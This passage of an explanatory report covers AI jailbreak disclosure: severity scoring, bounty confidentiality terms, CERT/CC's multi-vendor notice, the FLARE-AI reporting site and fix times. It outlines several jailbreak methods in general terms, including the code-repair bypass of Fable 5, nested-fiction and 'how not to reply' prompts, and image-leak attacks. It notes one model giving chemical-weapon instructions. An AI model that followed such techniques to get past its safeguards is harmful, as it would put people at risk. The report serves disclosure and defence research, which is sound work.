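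Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw that month would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it. A jailbreak that leads a model to the same flaw today scores zero because every scanner already detects it, so the attacker gains much less from the model's help.

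Publicity about a jailbreak lets more people use it, which raises its discoverability score. Publicity about the underlying software flaw has the opposite effect. A company that describes a jailbreak when announcing a fix may therefore make the jailbreak more dangerous. If the fix works, the company's own customers are safe, but a competitor with the same weakness is exposed to a technique that anyone can read about.

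The score can also change overnight, since a jailbreak known only to one trusted researcher gets a zero for discoverability but the maximum once somebody posts it publicly. A cautious developer would decide how urgently to act based on the score the jailbreak would get after a leak. Otherwise, persuading the researcher to keep quiet would make the fault look less urgent without fixing it.

A jailbreak's level can be raised if no fix will be available soon because it exploits "a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch". Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 arguably fits this description, since it depended on the model's ability to notice flaws while repairing code. But Anthropic had found that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, so on that evidence the capability gain would be close to zero. The government was worried about what else the bypass might unlock, which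 a score based only on the reported examples would not measure.

Anthropic promised to begin putting preliminary safeguards in place for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed their severity. It also said it was setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. Neither commitment sets a deadline for completing a repair, which would be hard to meet for faults that have no near-term fix.

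### Where a researcher can report one

In August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete way to report a jailbreak. Both writers have a stake in the subject, since Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments.

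Anthropic and OpenAI run bounty programmes that pay people for finding jailbreaks that concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must be accepted into the programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid them from disclosing any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without its consent. OpenAI's confidentiality terms cover every prompt, answer, finding and message. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that these terms leave it unclear whether a researcher may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. Researchers who refuse to sign have no safe place to report what they found, and some post it on X.

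Keeping a fixed jailbreak secret is easier to defend than keeping a fixed software flaw secret, because a filter may miss a reworded version of the jailbreak, and a description of the original gives readers a good starting point for writing one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would address this by keeping full prompts and harmful answers confidential. Researchers could still describe their work in general terms after the fix or after a set period, and could tell governments and other affected companies.

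Even a general description of a jailbreak can reveal a lot. Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's refusal by asking it to fix code instead of reviewing it, and that description gives away most of the method. But a confidentiality agreement with no end date also prevents customers and governments from learning how often a company's safeguards fail, and it leaves a slow company with little pressure to repair them faster.

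Anthropic has used less restrictive terms elsewhere. Its programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, launched after the export controls, pays nothing but requires no confidentiality agreement. Researchers can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and can report the same jailbreak to other companies. Anthropic's general bounty policy of May 2026 excludes jailbreaks but gives an email address for reporting them. In that policy, Anthropic asks researchers to wait for its written confirmation before disclosing a flaw. For flaws that Anthropic finds in other people's software, its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* sets a target of publishing details after 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, or after a patch comes out.

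Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains why Anthropic is more open about hacking than about weapons, and the timing supports them. The subjects also differ in that programmers can repair a software flaw that a jailbreak exposes, whereas people can't be made immune to a newly published poison. This is a good reason to keep the model's answers secret permanently, but a much weaker reason to hide that a jailbreak existed and that the company fixed it.

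Google has excluded jailbreaks from its bounty programme. Google (2023) ruled out cases in which people produce forbidden content in their own sessions. Its dedicated AI programme of October 2025 kept that exclusion but offered up to $20,000 for attacks that alter a victim's account or data, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Google as saying that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples, much as Peng and colleagues' retrained filter did.

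The two sides seem to have different repairs in mind. A filter leaves the underlying weakness in place, as Google says, but it can stop a known jailbreak from spreading in the meantime, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue. Google needs good reports for either kind of repair. It directs people to the reporting buttons in its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these, they could flag a bad answer but couldn't explain the method that produced it, and they received no acknowledgement.

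xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, provides an email address for faults in its models. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given detailed instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suggest that companies may avoid engaging with such reports because a record of known risks could help somebody sue them. That is possible, but one unanswered email could also mean that too few people were reading the inbox.

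### Telling every affected company

When researchers find a software flaw, they usually tell the vendor privately and agree to an embargo, a period of weeks or months in which they publish nothing. The vendor releases a patch, and an advisory then lists the versions customers should replace. If several vendors have the same flaw, a coordinator can notify them all. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done this since 1988.

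Some of these steps are different for hosted models. Customers have nothing to install, so the company can safely publish an advisory as soon as it has updated its servers, as long as the fix holds. But it can rarely declare a particular version safe, as a software company can, because a reworded jailbreak may still work. Companies that share no code can also share a weakness, which makes it harder to work out who needs to know.

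The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) tried its usual process on two jailbreaks, which it describes in *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). One used a fictional scene inside another, and the other began by asking a model how not to reply. The first affected services from eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and the second affected services from seven of those companies. Almost identical wording worked on each service, which CERT/CC took as evidence of a systemic weakness.

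CERT/CC gave the companies different amounts of warning before it published its notice on 25 April. It notified OpenAI and four others on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, which gave OpenAI 50 days to respond and X 17. Microsoft's Copilot was among the affected services, but the notice does not list Microsoft among the notified vendors.

The notice also does not make clear which companies had fixed which jailbreak. CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had provided statements and changed their services, but it printed only DeepSeek's statement, which called the problem an ordinary jailbreak and not a flaw in its system's architecture. The notice marks DeepSeek as unaffected by the first jailbreak, although its description includes DeepSeek among the affected services. It lists the status of the other six companies as "unknown" for both jailbreaks. Customers therefore could not find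 out from the notice whether their service was safe, even though it gave attackers two general techniques and the names of the services to try them on.

A fix can give the same kind of hint even without a notice. Johann Rehberger had reported image leaks to both Microsoft and OpenAI. In 2023 Microsoft generally stopped images from loading in Bing Chat, seven months before OpenAI introduced its first check on the leaks. In those months, anyone who wondered why Bing had stopped showing images could have tried the same attack on ChatGPT. Nobody is known to have found the attack that way, but Microsoft could not have hidden such a visible change.

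The best argument for telling all affected companies about a flaw together is that if only one knows, its competitors may first learn of the flaw from its fix, at the same moment as attackers. Telling them all at the start lets them prepare fixes in private and release them at about the same time. The embargo on disclosing the flaw still needs a deadline, or the slowest company could leave everyone else's users exposed.

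Researchers who find a flaw in an AI system now have to do most of the work of alerting developers themselves. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) began with a survey of 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. Only three let people report anonymously, and the survey found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw. The forms ranged from seven fields to 53, and telling a dozen organisations about one flaw could take a day or more, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). Only CERT/CC's and Google's forms asked whether the reporter had already made the flaw public or was about to. Companies need this information to judge how urgent a flaw is.

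FLARE-AI is an open-source website meant to replace these forms with one. The reporter fills in at least six fields. The site then produces a standard report and suggests developers, security agencies and databases, from which the reporter chooses the recipients. One option is CERT/CC, whose staff can look for the same weakness elsewhere and contact the other vendors, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. When it launched in July 2026, the site was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Longpre and colleagues had tested it with security researchers but had not yet measured whether it led to more reports or faster repairs.

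Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house to do more than pass on reports. It would grade each jailbreak by a common standard, notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at once, and set an embargo. Afterwards it would help the researcher publish, pay a reward from a fund supported by the developers, and release statistics. Developers have already agreed to share information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but outsiders cannot see how much they use this arrangement.

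A clearing house would hold working jailbreaks, many of them not yet fixed, which attackers would want to steal. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this danger for any central system, which is partly why FLARE-AI does not store reports. Wider notification also means more people could leak a jailbreak before it is fixed. For open-weight models, an embargo protects people only until it ends, because old copies stay in use.

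### How long fixes take

The published cases include only a few repair times, such as five days for Dropbox's gap in the repeated-word filter, 18 days for Fable 5's new classifier and 81 days for ZombieAgent. In CERT/CC's notice, the vendors that changed their services had at most 50 days between notification and publication, but the notice gives no dates for the changes.

These figures don't yield a useful average. They cover different faults, and the Fable 5 figure is counted from a government order instead of a researcher's report. They also come from cases that somebody chose to publish. Barton-Cooper's report to xAI has no repair time, and reports still under confidentiality agreements appear in no public count. In software, dated patches and advisories let firms such as Mandiant estimate how quickly attackers exploit a flaw. Without similar dates for jailbreaks, nobody can tell how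 often attackers move on to a competitor after one company's fix.

Even bounty programmes reveal little about safeguards. A forum post, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, notes that OpenAI's safety bounty had rewarded only six reports, with a recent average payment of $250. The post's author thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems were already robust, but also suggests that few people knew about the programme or that OpenAI set its standards to avoid paying. Knowing how many reports OpenAI received and rejected would help distinguish between these explanations.

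Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for regular figures, for each model, on how often jailbreaks occur, how severe they are, and how long they take to fix. Time to fix would be a risky measure by itself, because a developer could score very well by blocking the exact prompt in each report within an hour. The next variant would then count as a new fault with its own quick repair.

Retesting would show whether reworded versions of a jailbreak still work after a fix. 0DIN, a bounty programme for AI flaws, tests new models against every jailbreak that has worked before. Its *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11*, written while Fable 5 was offline, gave a baseline of 11 jailbreaks for the model, and 0DIN planned to count again when Fable 5 returned. A developer could publish similar results for its own repairs, giving the date of the report, the date of the fix, and how many reworded versions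 still worked a month later.
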